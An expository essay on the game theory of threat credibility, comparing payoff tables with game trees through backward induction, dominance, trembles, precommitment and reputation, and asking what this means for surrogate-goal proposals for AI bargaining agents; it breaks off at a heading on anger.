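# Commitment and the credibility of threats in normal-form models of threat bargaining

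## Threats as sequences of moves and as payoff tables

Game theory studies decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In threat bargaining, one side announces that it will do harm unless the other gives something up, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. The extensive form represents this as a tree of moves, which shows who moves when and what they know at the time. The normal form is a table in which each player picks one complete plan, once, and every pair of plans has a payoff for each player. The choice of form matters more for threats than for most subjects, because carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off. The tree shows the decision to carry out the threat as a separate move, while the table includes it only as part of a complete plan.

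### What counts as a threat

A threat is a conditional announcement of harm that the speaker would not otherwise want to inflict. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a trader tells a competitor to leave the local market, or else she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If he leaves, she keeps her $100. If he stays and she carries out the threat, she spends the money only to make him worse off.

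In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, Schelling (1980) argues that the distinguishing feature of a threat is that the speaker says he will do something he would "manifestly prefer not to do" when the time comes. His examples include threats to call a costly strike over a few cents of wages and to bump a car that won't yield the right of way.

A threat must also be conditional. In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Schiller imagines a school bully on a tour of a medieval dungeon who demands another child's sandwich. When the child refuses, the bully says "I'm taking you to the iron maiden". Centuries earlier, a torturer might have said the same words to a prisoner in the same room. The bully has made a threat because the child can still hand over the sandwich, whereas the torturer is only announcing what comes next, since the prisoner can do nothing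 to prevent it.

Warnings look very similar to threats. For Schelling, someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway, while someone who says he will shoot is making a threat. For Schiller, a warning gives information about the situation the hearer is already in, while a threat tries to change that situation. Wedge threatens Biggs if she tells him that she will punch him for taking the last slice of pizza, but a bystander who tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him is giving a warning.

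The two tests can disagree. On Schiller's account, a sadist who would enjoy throwing the punch is an unusually credible threatener, but on Schelling's he is only giving a warning. I think most game theorists would agree that Schelling's usage suits bargaining models better, because nobody doubts that the sadist will follow through, so there is no puzzle to explain.

A promise is conditional in the same way as a threat, but it offers a benefit instead of a harm. Schelling prefers to define it as a commitment that the other party can choose to enforce or release. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a commentary on Schelling's book, points out that a promise must be carried out if it works, whereas a threat that works never has to be. Most threats also include a promise that the harm will not come if the target complies. In Schelling's example, spies will not come forward under a threat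 of relentless pursuit unless the pursuer also promises immunity to those who do.

Threats also differ from trade. Turning down an ordinary offer leaves both sides where they would have been had nobody made it, while turning down a threat leaves both worse off if the threatener follows through. The line is harder to find in practice, and Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, calls it "quite difficult" to draw. A supplier who says that deliveries will stop unless the price goes up is trading if the old price no longer covers his costs and threatening if it does, but the buyer may be unable to tell whether it does.

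### The game as a tree

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threat with two decisions and three quantities. R is the value of the resource that the threatener demands, T is the harm to the target if the threatener executes the threat, and C is the threatener's own loss from executing it. Baumann assumes that T is larger than C, and also larger than R, so the target would rather give up the resource than suffer the harm.

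Let R = 3, T = 10 and C = 1, and call this the running game. Payoffs list the target first. In the game tree, the target moves first. If he gives in, he transfers 3 units to the threatener and the game ends with payoffs (−3, 3). If he refuses, the threatener can either execute the threat, which gives (−10, −1), or back down, which gives (0, 0).

Both players know all of these numbers, and the threatener sees the target's answer before she chooses. The tree begins after she has made the threat, because making it does not itself lower her payoff. The tree also assumes that she keeps the implied promise not to hurt the target if he gives in, because it gives her no further move once he does.

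A strategy in such a game is a complete plan for what a player will do at each of their possible decision points, including those that play may never reach. Schelling pictures the players staying at home and sending agents with instructions for every contingency. The target's agent needs to be told only whether to give in or refuse. The threatener's agent needs to be told only whether to execute the threat or back down if the target refuses. The threatener has to choose one of these instructions even if the target then gives in and the agent never uses it. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes the same point about equilibria, which consist of whole plans, not just the moves players end up making. A threat can influence the target even if the threatener never executes it.

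### The same game as a table

Each player has two plans, and following each of the four pairs through the tree gives the payoffs in one cell of the table. If the target gives in, the game ends at the first move, so the threatener's plan has no effect and both cells in that row hold (−3, 3). If the target refuses, the threatener's plan takes effect, and the cells hold (−10, −1) and (0, 0).

| Target's plan | Threatener: execute if refused | Threatener: back down if refused |
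|---|---|---|
| Give in | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Refuse | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player could gain by changing only their own plan. In one equilibrium, the target refuses and the threatener backs down. Both get 0, while the target would get −3 by giving in and the threatener would get −1 by executing the threat. In another, the target gives in and the threatener plans to execute the threat if refused. The target gets −3 but would get −10 by refusing, and the threatener gets 3 whichever plan she holds.

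The remaining pairs of strategies are not equilibria. If the target gives in to a threatener who would back down, the target could gain 3 by refusing instead. If the target refuses a threatener who will execute the threat, the target would do better by giving in, and the threatener would do better by backing down.

The equilibrium in which the target gives in doesn't require the threatener to be certain to execute. If she executes with probability q, the target loses 10q on average by refusing and 3 by giving in, so giving in is a best reply whenever q ≥ 3/10, or in general q ≥ R/T. Any such q is also a best reply for the threatener, because she never has to carry out her plan when the target gives in. So for every q from 3/10 to 1, the table has an equilibrium in which the target gives in.

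The minimum probability at which a threat works, R/T, falls as the threatened harm T grows. If T were 300 instead of 10, a one per cent chance would be enough to extract the same 3 units. One might therefore agree with Schelling's remark that no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe.

That condition does not depend on C. In the running game, carrying out the threat hurts the target ten times as much as the threatener, but raising C from 1 to 50 would not change either kind of equilibrium. Schelling rejects the view that a threat works only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. He attributes this view to the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who summed up threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me".

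Rasmusen finds the same pair of equilibria in a market where a monopolist threatens a price war against any firm that enters. If a newcomer enters and the monopolist accommodates it, the newcomer earns 40 and the monopolist 50. If the monopolist fights, the newcomer loses 10 and the monopolist earns 0. If the newcomer stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist keeps 300. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the monopolist accommodates it. In the other, the newcomer stays out because it expects a fight, even though fighting would earn the monopolist less than accommodating.

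### Ties and dominance

One plan strictly dominates another if it is better against every plan the opponent might choose, and weakly dominates it if it is never worse and sometimes better. In the running game, backing down gives the threatener a higher payoff than executing if the target refuses (0 rather than −1). If the target gives in, the payoff is 3 either way, which is why the top row repeats a cell. Backing down therefore dominates executing only weakly. Neither of the target's plans dominates the other in either sense.

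Many analyses simplify a game by deleting strictly dominated plans, then any that become strictly dominated in the remaining game, and so on. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a paper on verifiable commitments, uses this procedure and restates the well-known result that the order of deletion does not affect the game that remains. The procedure deletes no plans from the running game.

Deleting weakly dominated plans removes "execute if refused", which a single payoff tie had kept from being strictly dominated. The target, now facing only a threatener who backs down, refuses. In general, though, the order of deletion can affect which cells survive. It did when Schelling used this procedure to solve a table of twelve rows and eight columns, although the payoffs in the surviving cells were the same either way.

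### Working backwards

The tree provides a more direct reason to doubt the equilibrium in which the target gives in. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a decision point where the player to move knows exactly where he is, and it includes everything that can follow. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

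The running game has two subgames: the whole tree and the part that begins after the target refuses. In the second, only the threatener moves, and she chooses between executing the threat, for a payoff of −1, and not executing it, for a payoff of 0. Executing with any probability above zero, whether 0.3 or 1, gives her an expected payoff below 0, so no plan to do so is an equilibrium of that subgame.

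Backward induction is the usual way to find the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rasmusen introduces it with Dixit and Nalebuff's advice to "look ahead and reason back". The analysis starts at the last decision, where the threatener, once refused, backs down. The target foresees this and refuses, because refusing gives it 0 rather than −3. Baumann states that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever C is above zero.

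The size of C doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. If C were zero, the threatener would be indifferent after a refusal, and a plan to execute the threat would pass the test. If C were negative, she would want to execute it, the target would give in, and her threat would be what Schelling calls a warning.

The same reasoning applies to longer game trees. Rasmusen applies it to nuisance suits, which are lawsuits with little chance of success that a plaintiff brings in the hope of a settlement. The plaintiff pays to file and then demands a sum, which the defendant accepts or rejects. If the defendant rejects it, the plaintiff either drops the case or goes to trial. He would drop the case, because his expected winnings at trial are less than his costs. The defendant therefore rejects any demand, and the plaintiff, foreseeing this, never files. This holds even if a trial would cost the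 defendant far more than the plaintiff.

One can reach this conclusion without assuming that everyone reasons backward from the end of the game. If a target who means to give in refuses by mistake one time in a hundred, planning to execute the threat lowers the threatener's average payoff by 0.01 compared with planning to back down. The difference is small, but it breaks the tie between the two plans, so she now does better by planning to back down. Rasmusen also uses such mistakes, which game theorists call trembles, to rule out the monopolist's price war.

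This analysis shows that a threat of this sort needs support from outside the game in the running example, such as a step that binds the threatener in advance, but it doesn't show that real threats fail. The table alone also doesn't single out the equilibrium that the order of moves would favour. Osborne (2018) cautions more generally, in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, that a table is not the natural model when players act in sequence.

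### Where surrogate goals come in

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that threats target something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. Baumann's example is an agent who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and so faces demands to pay or die. She decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the change works, a threatener will now threaten to make the sphere. She should respond as she would have responded to the death threat, which may well mean paying. But if she refuses and the threatener follows through, the threatener makes the sphere instead of killing her. Baumann thinks that people would find it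 hard to change their goals this way and that advanced AI systems could more realistically do it.

In the running game, an ideal surrogate goal would change the payoffs in only one cell. If the target refused and the threatener carried out the threat, the target would lose 0 instead of 10 by his original values, and the threatener would still lose 1. But by backward induction, play never reaches that cell, so the target has no reason to fear it. Most formal work on surrogate goals starts from payoff tables, where the threat can still succeed in equilibrium. Does the case for surrogate goals depend on that equilibrium, which backward induction rules out?

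## What a payoff table assumes about a threat

In a payoff table, "execute if refused" might stand for a plan that the threatener can drop once the target refuses, or for a commitment that she can't drop. It might also describe a threatener who is free to choose but prefers to execute because something has changed her payoffs. The tables for these situations look much alike, but they support different conclusions about whether the target has anything to fear.

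### A plan, a commitment and a change of payoffs

The table for the running game comes from its tree, in which the threatener decides only after she hears the target's answer. "Execute if refused" is a plan for that decision, and nothing commits her to it. The target can still give in at equilibrium, because the threatener then never has to act on her plan. This plan table therefore neither assumes that the threat is credible nor tests whether it is, so anyone who selects the equilibrium in which the target gives in needs a separate reason to think the threat is credible.

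Now suppose that the threatener acts before she hears the target's answer. She can arm a device that will harm him automatically if he refuses, or she can leave it unarmed, in which case she will back down after a refusal. Arming it does not in itself lower her payoff, and the target can't see whether she has done it.

| Target's plan | Threaten and commit | Threaten without committing |
|---|---|---|
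| Give in | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Refuse | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

This table differs from the plan table only in its headings, but the left-hand column now represents a commitment that the threatener can't drop later. If she has committed and the target refuses, he loses 10 and she loses 1, whatever she would by then prefer. The table assumes credibility in the sense that a threatener who commits will execute. It doesn't specify whether she has committed, so the target has to guess.

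In this version, the threatener moves once, before the target answers, and the target answers without knowing what she did. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so both equilibria are subgame perfect, including the one in which the target gives in.

The game changes again if the target can see the device. He can now make his answer depend on what he sees, which gives him four plans.

| Target's plan | Threaten and commit | Threaten without committing |
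|---|---|---|
| Always give in | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Give in only if she has committed | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Always refuse | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Give in only if she has not committed | −10, −1 | −3, 3 |

Giving in only to a committed threatener weakly dominates each of his other plans. If he follows it, she gets 3 by committing and 0 otherwise, so she commits and he gives in. Backward induction gives the same outcome. The table also has an equilibrium in which he refuses whatever he sees and she doesn't commit. But that equilibrium relies on his willingness to lose 10 when he could lose 3, which is just as doubtful as her willingness to carry out the threat in the original tree.

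A threatener who is still free to back down can also be credible, if backing down would leave her worse off than carrying out the threat. She might, for example, have left a deposit of 2 with a third party, who will keep it if the target refuses and she does nothing.

| Target's plan | Threatener: execute if refused | Threatener: back down if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Refuse | −10, −1 | 0, −2 |

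After a refusal she loses 1 by executing and 2 by backing down, so she executes. The target therefore gives in, and no equilibrium remains in which he refuses. Any deposit above 1 would have the same effect. Here we can check by backward induction that the threat is credible, but the −2 itself needs a justification. In Rasmusen's nuisance suits, for example, a plaintiff's threat to go to trial can be credible if he gets something other than money from a trial, but then one needs a reason to think that he does.

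The changed payoffs can also belong to someone other than the threatener. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies players who send representatives to play for them. Public instructions bind the representatives, and a player may pay her representative on a scale that differs from her own preferences. A threatener could in principle use such a contract to reward her representative for carrying out the threat. The representative would then want to carry it out, although the threatener would still lose by it.

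Slantchev (2014) draws much the same distinction in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence. He separates ways of acquiring credibility that reduce one's freedom of action from those that manipulate future payoffs, and adds a third group that manipulate risk. The device belongs to the first group and the deposit to the second.

When an author doesn't say which situation a table describes, readers can ask what the threatener would do if she could reconsider after a refusal. She would back down if she had only a plan, but she would still carry out the threat if she had a deposit at stake. If she has armed the device, she has no decision left to make.

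### What deletion does to the threat

Any method that uses only the payoffs must treat the plan table and the hidden-device table alike. Backing down in the first and not committing in the second are only weakly dominant, because the threatener gets 3 either way when the target gives in.

The same tie appears whenever keeping a threat ready doesn't lower the threatener's payoff and the threatener need not carry it out if the target gives in. Deleting strictly dominated plans therefore doesn't remove the threat, however much carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never play strictly dominated actions and that removing those actions doesn't change how they play the rest. They make no such assumption about weakly dominated actions, so their rule removes nothing from the running example, which affects the safe Pareto improvements one can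 build on it.

A small change to the payoffs can reverse this. Suppose it costs the threatener 0.01 to stay ready to execute, perhaps because she has to pay someone to stand by. Planning to execute now gives her 2.99 if the target gives in and −1.01 if he refuses. Planning to back down gives her 3 and 0, so it strictly dominates. Strict deletion removes the threat and then removes giving in, since the target prefers 0 to −3. Suppose instead that readiness brings her 0.01, perhaps because her associates admire it. Executing then gives her 3.01 and −0.99, neither plan dominates the other, and the threat survives weak deletion too. A real threatener probably has some small cost or benefit of this kind, so the exact tie is weak support for either conclusion.

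The order of weak deletion can also matter more than it did in Schelling's table. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) give a table with four rows and three columns in which two rows are weakly dominated. Deleting both rows at once and then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated plans leaves a single cell. Starting with just one of the two rows leaves four cells, whose payoffs differ. They attribute this to a hidden assumption that players regard a plan deleted in a later round as much more likely than one deleted earlier.

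They do accept one limited version of the procedure as well motivated. It removes every weakly dominated plan in a single round, then applies strict deletion for as many rounds as the game allows. They cite several derivations of it. Dekel and Fudenberg derived it by assuming small uncertainty about payoffs, and Börgers by assuming that the players' rationality is almost common knowledge. Ben-Porath derived it for a broad class of trees in which players see every earlier move.

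The running example requires this sequence. Weak deletion removes the threat, and strict deletion then removes giving in. Only one plan is weakly dominated at the start, so only one order of deletion is possible.

The same procedure doesn't rule out every threat. With the deposit, it removes first backing down, then refusing. With the visible device, it removes all of the target's plans except giving in to a committed threatener, then the threatener's option of not committing. So weak deletion separates credible threats from empty ones, at least in these small tables. The threat with the hidden device fails, which seems right, since a commitment the target can't see gives him no reason to behave differently.

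### Allowing for mistakes

A small chance of a mistaken refusal breaks the tie between the threatener's two plans. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, built such mistakes into a definition of equilibrium. He had earlier used "perfect" for what game theorists now call subgame-perfect equilibrium, but came to consider that usage premature because the older definition left some difficulties about parts of the game that play never reaches. He kept "perfect" for a stricter requirement that only some subgame-perfect equilibria meet.

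Luo, Qian and Sun describe the stricter "trembling hand" test in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*. Each player may, with some small probability, choose any plan he didn't intend. An equilibrium passes if every player's intended plan stays a best reply to some series of such mistakes whose probabilities shrink towards zero.

In the running game, let the target intend to give in but refuse by mistake with probability ε. Let the threatener plan to execute with probability q if he refuses. With probability 1 − ε she receives 3, and with probability ε she meets a refusal and loses q on average. Her expected payoff is

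3(1 − ε) − qε.

For any ε above zero, however small, this is largest when q = 0, so she should plan to back down. But the target gives in only if q is at least 3/10. Every equilibrium in which he gives in, from q = 3/10 to q = 1, therefore fails the test.

The equilibrium in which he refuses and she backs down passes the test. If he intends to refuse, he almost always does, and she then loses by executing the threat. When he gives in by mistake, she gets 3 under either plan. If she intends to back down but executes the threat by mistake with probability δ, he loses 10δ on average by refusing, which is less than the 3 he would lose by giving in as long as δ is below 3/10.

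With the deposit, planning to execute gives her 3(1 − ε) − ε, while planning to back down gives her 3(1 − ε) − 2ε, so she does better by planning to execute.

One might object that the test gives too much weight to very small losses. If the target errs once in a thousand times, a threatener who plans to execute loses 0.001 in expectation. If she also gained 0.01 from being ready to execute, she would keep her plan as long as the target erred less than once in a hundred times. I think trembles decide between the two plans only when nothing else distinguishes them. They give no reason to expect that a real threatener with a slight taste for toughness will back down.

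Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that equilibria that pass Selten's test on a table never use weakly dominated plans, but in larger games those that pass it on a tree sometimes do. This is because a player with several moves in a tree may have to allow for her own later mistakes as well as her opponent's. In the running game each player moves only once, so Selten's test and weak dominance rule out the same equilibria.

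### Whether the table loses information

Selten argued that the normal form is an inadequate representation of the game tree because one can't detect subgame perfection in it. He proposed an "agent normal form", in which a separate agent with the player's payoffs makes the decision at each point where that player might have to move. This changes nothing in the running game, because each player has just one such point. It would make a difference if, say, the threatener first decided whether to make the threat and later decided whether to execute it.

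The opposing view goes back to von Neumann, who in 1928 defined games as sequences of moves and then argued that one could reduce all of them to a single simultaneous choice of plans. Quesada (2001) disagrees with this view in *The normal form is not sufficient*, where he calls it the "sufficiency of the normal form principle". The principle holds that the normal form contains everything needed to analyse and solve the game tree. The intuition is that a player who can foresee every situation loses nothing by deciding in advance what to do in each.

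The most influential modern defence came from Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*. They asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Invariance means the solution should depend only on the reduced normal form, which is the table left after deleting any plan whose payoffs duplicate those of another plan or a mixture of others. Two trees with the same reduced table should therefore have the same solution.

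The running game and the game with the hidden device are such a pair. Subgame perfection rules out giving in when the threatener decides after the refusal, but allows it when she has secretly armed the device beforehand. For someone who accepts invariance, this is a defect, because the threatener faces the same payoffs in both games and the target knows equally little about what she will do. A good solution should treat the games alike, as the one-round deletion procedure does by ruling out giving in for both.

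Someone who thinks that the tree matters could reply that a threatener with an armed device will carry out the threat if the target refuses, while one with only a plan won't. This is true, but it describes what would happen after she chose the left-hand column and gives her no reason to choose it. In the hidden-device game, a target who suspects that she has armed the device should give in, and she would like him to suspect it, but arming it brings her no benefit and some risk. The reply seems to me stronger when the target can see the device, but then the table has four rows instead of two, so invariance doesn't require the same answer.

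Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, start from the same tension. Trees with the same reduced normal form can have different subgames, so it is hard to believe both that subgames matter and that the reduced table is enough. They identify a property, strategic independence, that the reduced normal form captures, and use it to define subgames within the table itself. They can then reason in ways that correspond to subgame perfection and some of its refinements without going back to the tree.

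In the running game, the threatener's two columns differ only in the row where the target refuses, so she can choose between them as if he had refused. In that row, executing the threat gives her −1 and backing down gives her 0. Backward induction uses the same comparison at the end of the tree, so the table contains the information needed to reject the threat, even though Nash equilibrium does not use it.

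Other papers find similar agreement in different ways. Bicchieri and Schulte's *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (1996) compares reasoning about weak dominance in the table with reasoning about a sequential version of it in the tree. In finite games where players remember their own past moves and knowledge, both kinds of reasoning leave exactly the same strategies. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) combines an axiom of backward induction with two invariance axioms, which require that adding irrelevant strategies or players not change the solution. Later versions of Kohlberg and Mertens's stability satisfy all three axioms. So one can insist on backward induction and still hold that equivalent games should have the same solution.

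The tree is still worth keeping, partly because it shows where to begin. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, show that for games that iterated deletion can solve, the calculation is equivalent to backward induction in some tree. But only the tree shows the analyst how to carry out the deletions. This hardly matters in a table as small as the running game's, but the right order would be much harder to see in one with twelve rows and eight columns.

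We also can't always work back from a payoff table to the situation it represents. In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger accept that the reduced normal form contains, in a precise sense, all strategically relevant information, but they show that it may be impossible to reconstruct the game tree from it. The lost information can be just what we want to know about a threat, namely whether the threatener still has a decision to make after a refusal.

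The exact tie in the top row also creates a problem for models in which players learn. *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* argues that tables are in general inadequate representations of trees, because learning and evolution in trees typically have features that a small disturbance would destroy, while in tables they almost never do. In the running game, if all targets give in, threateners earn 3 with either plan, so experience gives them no reason to shift from one to the other. Any mixture with at least a 3/10 chance of execution can persist. If the four cells are treated as independent and the top-left one is lowered by 0.01, threateners slowly drift towards backing down, until targets start to refuse. That change is impossible in the tree, because the two top cells are a single outcome there.

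### The argument from precommitment

The debate on surrogate goals includes a shorter argument for working with tables. Any sequential game whose players know each other's payoffs has a normal form. Leaving aside the effort of computing it, one can replace the game with that table and apply known results about tables. Some of the plans in the table may fail subgame perfection, but according to the argument this does not matter because the players can precommit. A player who can bind herself to a plan in advance doesn't have to want to follow it later. The argument does not extend to players who are unsure of each other's payoffs.

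The step from the tree to the table is uncontroversial. The argument depends mainly on the premise about precommitment, which is stronger than it looks. Backward induction rejected the threat because of one decision, the threatener's choice after a refusal. Her precommitment must therefore cover that choice, be made before the target answers, and still hold when she would gain 1 by escaping from it. A public announcement that she means to execute would meet none of these requirements unless something penalized or prevented going back on it.

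The target must also be able to find out about the commitment. If he can't, precommitting turns her plan into the hidden device. The objection from subgame perfection then disappears, but the objection from weak dominance remains, because arming the device in secret still gains her nothing and leaves her worse off if he refuses. For the threat to work, the premise needs to include a way for her to show him what she has done. If she can show him, he has plans that the two-by-two table leaves out, such as giving in only if he sees that she has committed.

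The target can also precommit if the ability is general. If he visibly binds himself to refuse before the threatener has bound herself, she backs down, because that gets her 0 and committing to execute gets her −1. Assuming that players can precommit therefore removes an objection to the equilibrium in which he gives in, but it is no reason to expect that equilibrium rather than the one in which she backs down. To choose between them, one would need to know who can commit first, or what happens if both try at once.

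In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, by contrast, the original players can bind their representatives with instructions that both sides see, so choosing instructions is itself a game in which both sides precommit. The representatives then play the game they receive "without further abilities to credibly commit". Oesterheld and Conitzer need this restriction in most games because deleting strictly dominated actions becomes implausible once representatives can make their own commitments. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, but two representatives might well cooperate if they could make their commitments depend on each other's.

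This is in tension with the argument from precommitment if one applies both to the same players at the same stage, because precommitment relies on an ability to commit that the other argument has to exclude. One can reconcile them by writing the commitments into the table as actions and assuming that nobody can make any more. A representative then chooses "threaten and commit" once, like any other move. If the table lists only "execute if refused", and the representative is free to reconsider after a refusal, the threat is again only a plan, and she would do better to drop it.

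## Why threats lack credibility and what can supply it

By backward induction, the threatener in the running game backs down after a refusal, so the target can refuse safely. This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Executing the threat costs her something and brings her nothing that she values for its own sake.
2. The target has already refused, and harming him can't change that.
3. Nothing that happens to her later depends on whether she executes.
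4. She makes the choice herself after the refusal, with both options open.
5. The target knows all of this.

Anyone who thinks a particular threat is credible must reject at least one of these premises. Schelling observes that a threatener who would rather not carry out the threat still has an incentive to commit herself to it beforehand if she thinks it will work.

A remedy doesn't have to be perfect, since the target gives in once he puts the chance of execution at 3/10 or more.

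### Giving up the choice

The most direct remedy is to irreversibly remove the option of backing down where the target can see it, as the threatener did with the visible device. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the parties to an accident may lose the ability to prevent it at different times. A bargainer who commits herself leaves the last chance to avoid the harm with the other side. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield.

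Slantchev works out the gain from such a step in a game where two countries each decide whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he finds most reasonable, each escalates with probability 1/5 and has an expected payoff of −0.2. If one country first visibly removes its own option of holding back, the other holds back and the first gets 1.

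Automatic execution is dangerous when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener. Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite. Suppose the threatener's device goes off by mistake with probability e after the target has given in. Execution lowers her payoff by only 1, so she expects 3 − e and gains from the threat at any error rate. If execution lowered her payoff by 100, she would expect 3 − 100e, and an error rate above three per cent would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

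The terms of the commitment must also be unambiguous. Once the target has refused, both sides would prefer that the threat not be carried out, and any vagueness helps them avoid it. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give less aid to countries with unsound policies. Schelling reports that this threat was implausible because the agency had not yet set the base aid figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had penalised anyone. He recommends attaching threats to visible acts, even unimportant ones. For example, it may be easier to credibly threaten punishment for carrying weapons than for using them.

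The threatener can also hand the decision to an agent who prefers to carry out the threat after a refusal and whom she cannot call off. In the running game, an agent who bears none of the cost and earns any fee for carrying out the threat would be enough. Schelling gives the example of a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents.

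Some Cold War proposals would have given West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons in Europe. Slantchev explains that the Germans were thought able to commit much more credibly than the Americans to using these weapons against a Russian invasion. He adds that delegation fails if the target doesn't believe in it. For example, a ruler used to totalitarian government may not accept that Congress constrains a president.

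### Making it expensive to back down

The deposit of 2 in the previous section made backing down worse for the threatener than carrying out the threat, but only if we assume that the third party holding it would insist on keeping it. Schelling calls such a penalty a "transfer cost" because the money she loses goes to someone who can be brought into the bargaining.

After a refusal, the holder of the deposit gets 2 if the threatener backs down and nothing if she executes the threat. He expects her to execute it, so he gains 0.5 if she offers him that much to cancel the arrangement, and she loses 0.5 instead of 1. The target would gladly contribute too, since he would lose 10 if she executed the threat. Cancelling leaves the three of them better off by 11 in total, and a target who expects them to cancel has much less reason to give in.

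The penalty is reliable only if the parties can't easily reach the person it is owed to, or if that person won't renegotiate. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that it would be too difficult to bring them all into the talks. He also imagines firms that specialise in such contracts and whose business depends on never releasing anyone from them.

An angry public is less willing to accept a compromise. Union officials sometimes stir up their members before wage talks, plausibly to show management that they would lose their positions if they accepted less than they had demanded. National representatives do something similar when they make public statements that would expose them to charges of appeasement if they conceded. The tactic works only if people know both what their side demanded and what it got, since otherwise they can't punish a retreat.

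### Reputation

Carrying out a threat may also be worthwhile if the threatener expects to threaten others later. A union that bargains with many employers can stake its reputation on each negotiation in a way that an employer with one plant and one union can't.

Suppose that after each target there is a probability d that the threatener will meet another, who knows what she did before, and that future targets give in as long as she has never backed down. Carrying out a threat lowers her payoff by 1 today and preserves an expected 3d/(1 − d) in later gains, so she is willing to do it whenever d is at least 1/4. There is also an equilibrium in which every target expects her to back down whatever she has done before. Carrying out the threat then gains her nothing, so she backs down. Slantchev lists the conditions for building a reputation, all of which he thinks are difficult to achieve: the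 players must care enough about the future, expect to interact for a long time, and carry reputations over from one dispute to related ones.

Reputation faces a different problem when everyone knows which target is last. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Selten describes a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If he enters, each gets 2 if the chain cooperates and 0 if it starts a price war. In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it cooperates. The nineteenth competitor knows that a price war against him couldn't deter the twentieth, so he enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that in the chain's place he would still fight the early entrants, and he expected this to deter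 later ones.

Kreps and Wilson replied in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) by relaxing the assumption that the target knows everything. In their model, entrants think there is a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning it prefers to fight. An ordinary chain can then gain by behaving like a tough one.

The running game has the same structure, so one can calculate how small that chance may be. Suppose two targets remain, and both believe with probability p, below 0.3, that the threatener is tough, meaning she always executes her threats. An ordinary threatener backs down against the last target, so that target gives in only if he believes by then that she is tough with probability at least 0.3.

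Suppose the second-to-last target refuses. If an ordinary threatener always backed down here, executing would convince the last target that she was tough, so she could lose 1 now and gain 3 from him. If she always executed, he would learn nothing from it and would refuse, and she would have lost 1 for nothing. In equilibrium she executes just often enough that an execution raises his belief that she is tough to 0.3. He then gives in one time in three, which makes her indifferent between executing and backing down.

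By Bayes' rule, the probability of execution across both types of threatener is p/0.3. The second-to-last target gives in if this is at least 0.3, that is, if p is at least 0.09. Repeating the argument gives a threshold of (R/T)ⁿ when n targets remain. The threshold is 0.027 with three targets left, 0.0081 with four, and about six in a million with ten.

If p is one per cent and there are 20 targets, the first 17 give in, so the threatener doesn't have to execute any threats against them. The eighteenth refuses, because one per cent is below the threshold of 2.7 per cent. An ordinary threatener then executes about one time in ten. If she does, the nineteenth target's belief rises to 9 per cent. If she backs down, she reveals that she is ordinary, and the last two targets refuse.

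This removes much of the paradox, but it depends on the targets suspecting that the threatener might be irrationally tough. Suspecting that she might be unusually timid would not help her. It also helps little if she will only ever meet one target, because the threat then works only if he thinks it at least 30 per cent likely that she is tough.

Schelling suggests that a threatener with a single target can create a series by splitting up the threat. If a donor threatens to end all foreign aid, the recipient may not believe it, because that would obviously hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the recipient can learn from the first few cuts. This removes the premise that the refusal is already final, because the target can still change his answer after the first cut. In the running game, the threatener might inflict the harm in ten steps, each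 lowering his payoff by 1 and hers by 0.1. If the last step is known, backward induction defeats this plan just as it defeated the chain's. But the target now needs only a slight suspicion that she will go on, and she can strengthen that suspicion by carrying out one step, at a tenth of the original loss to herself.

### Anger

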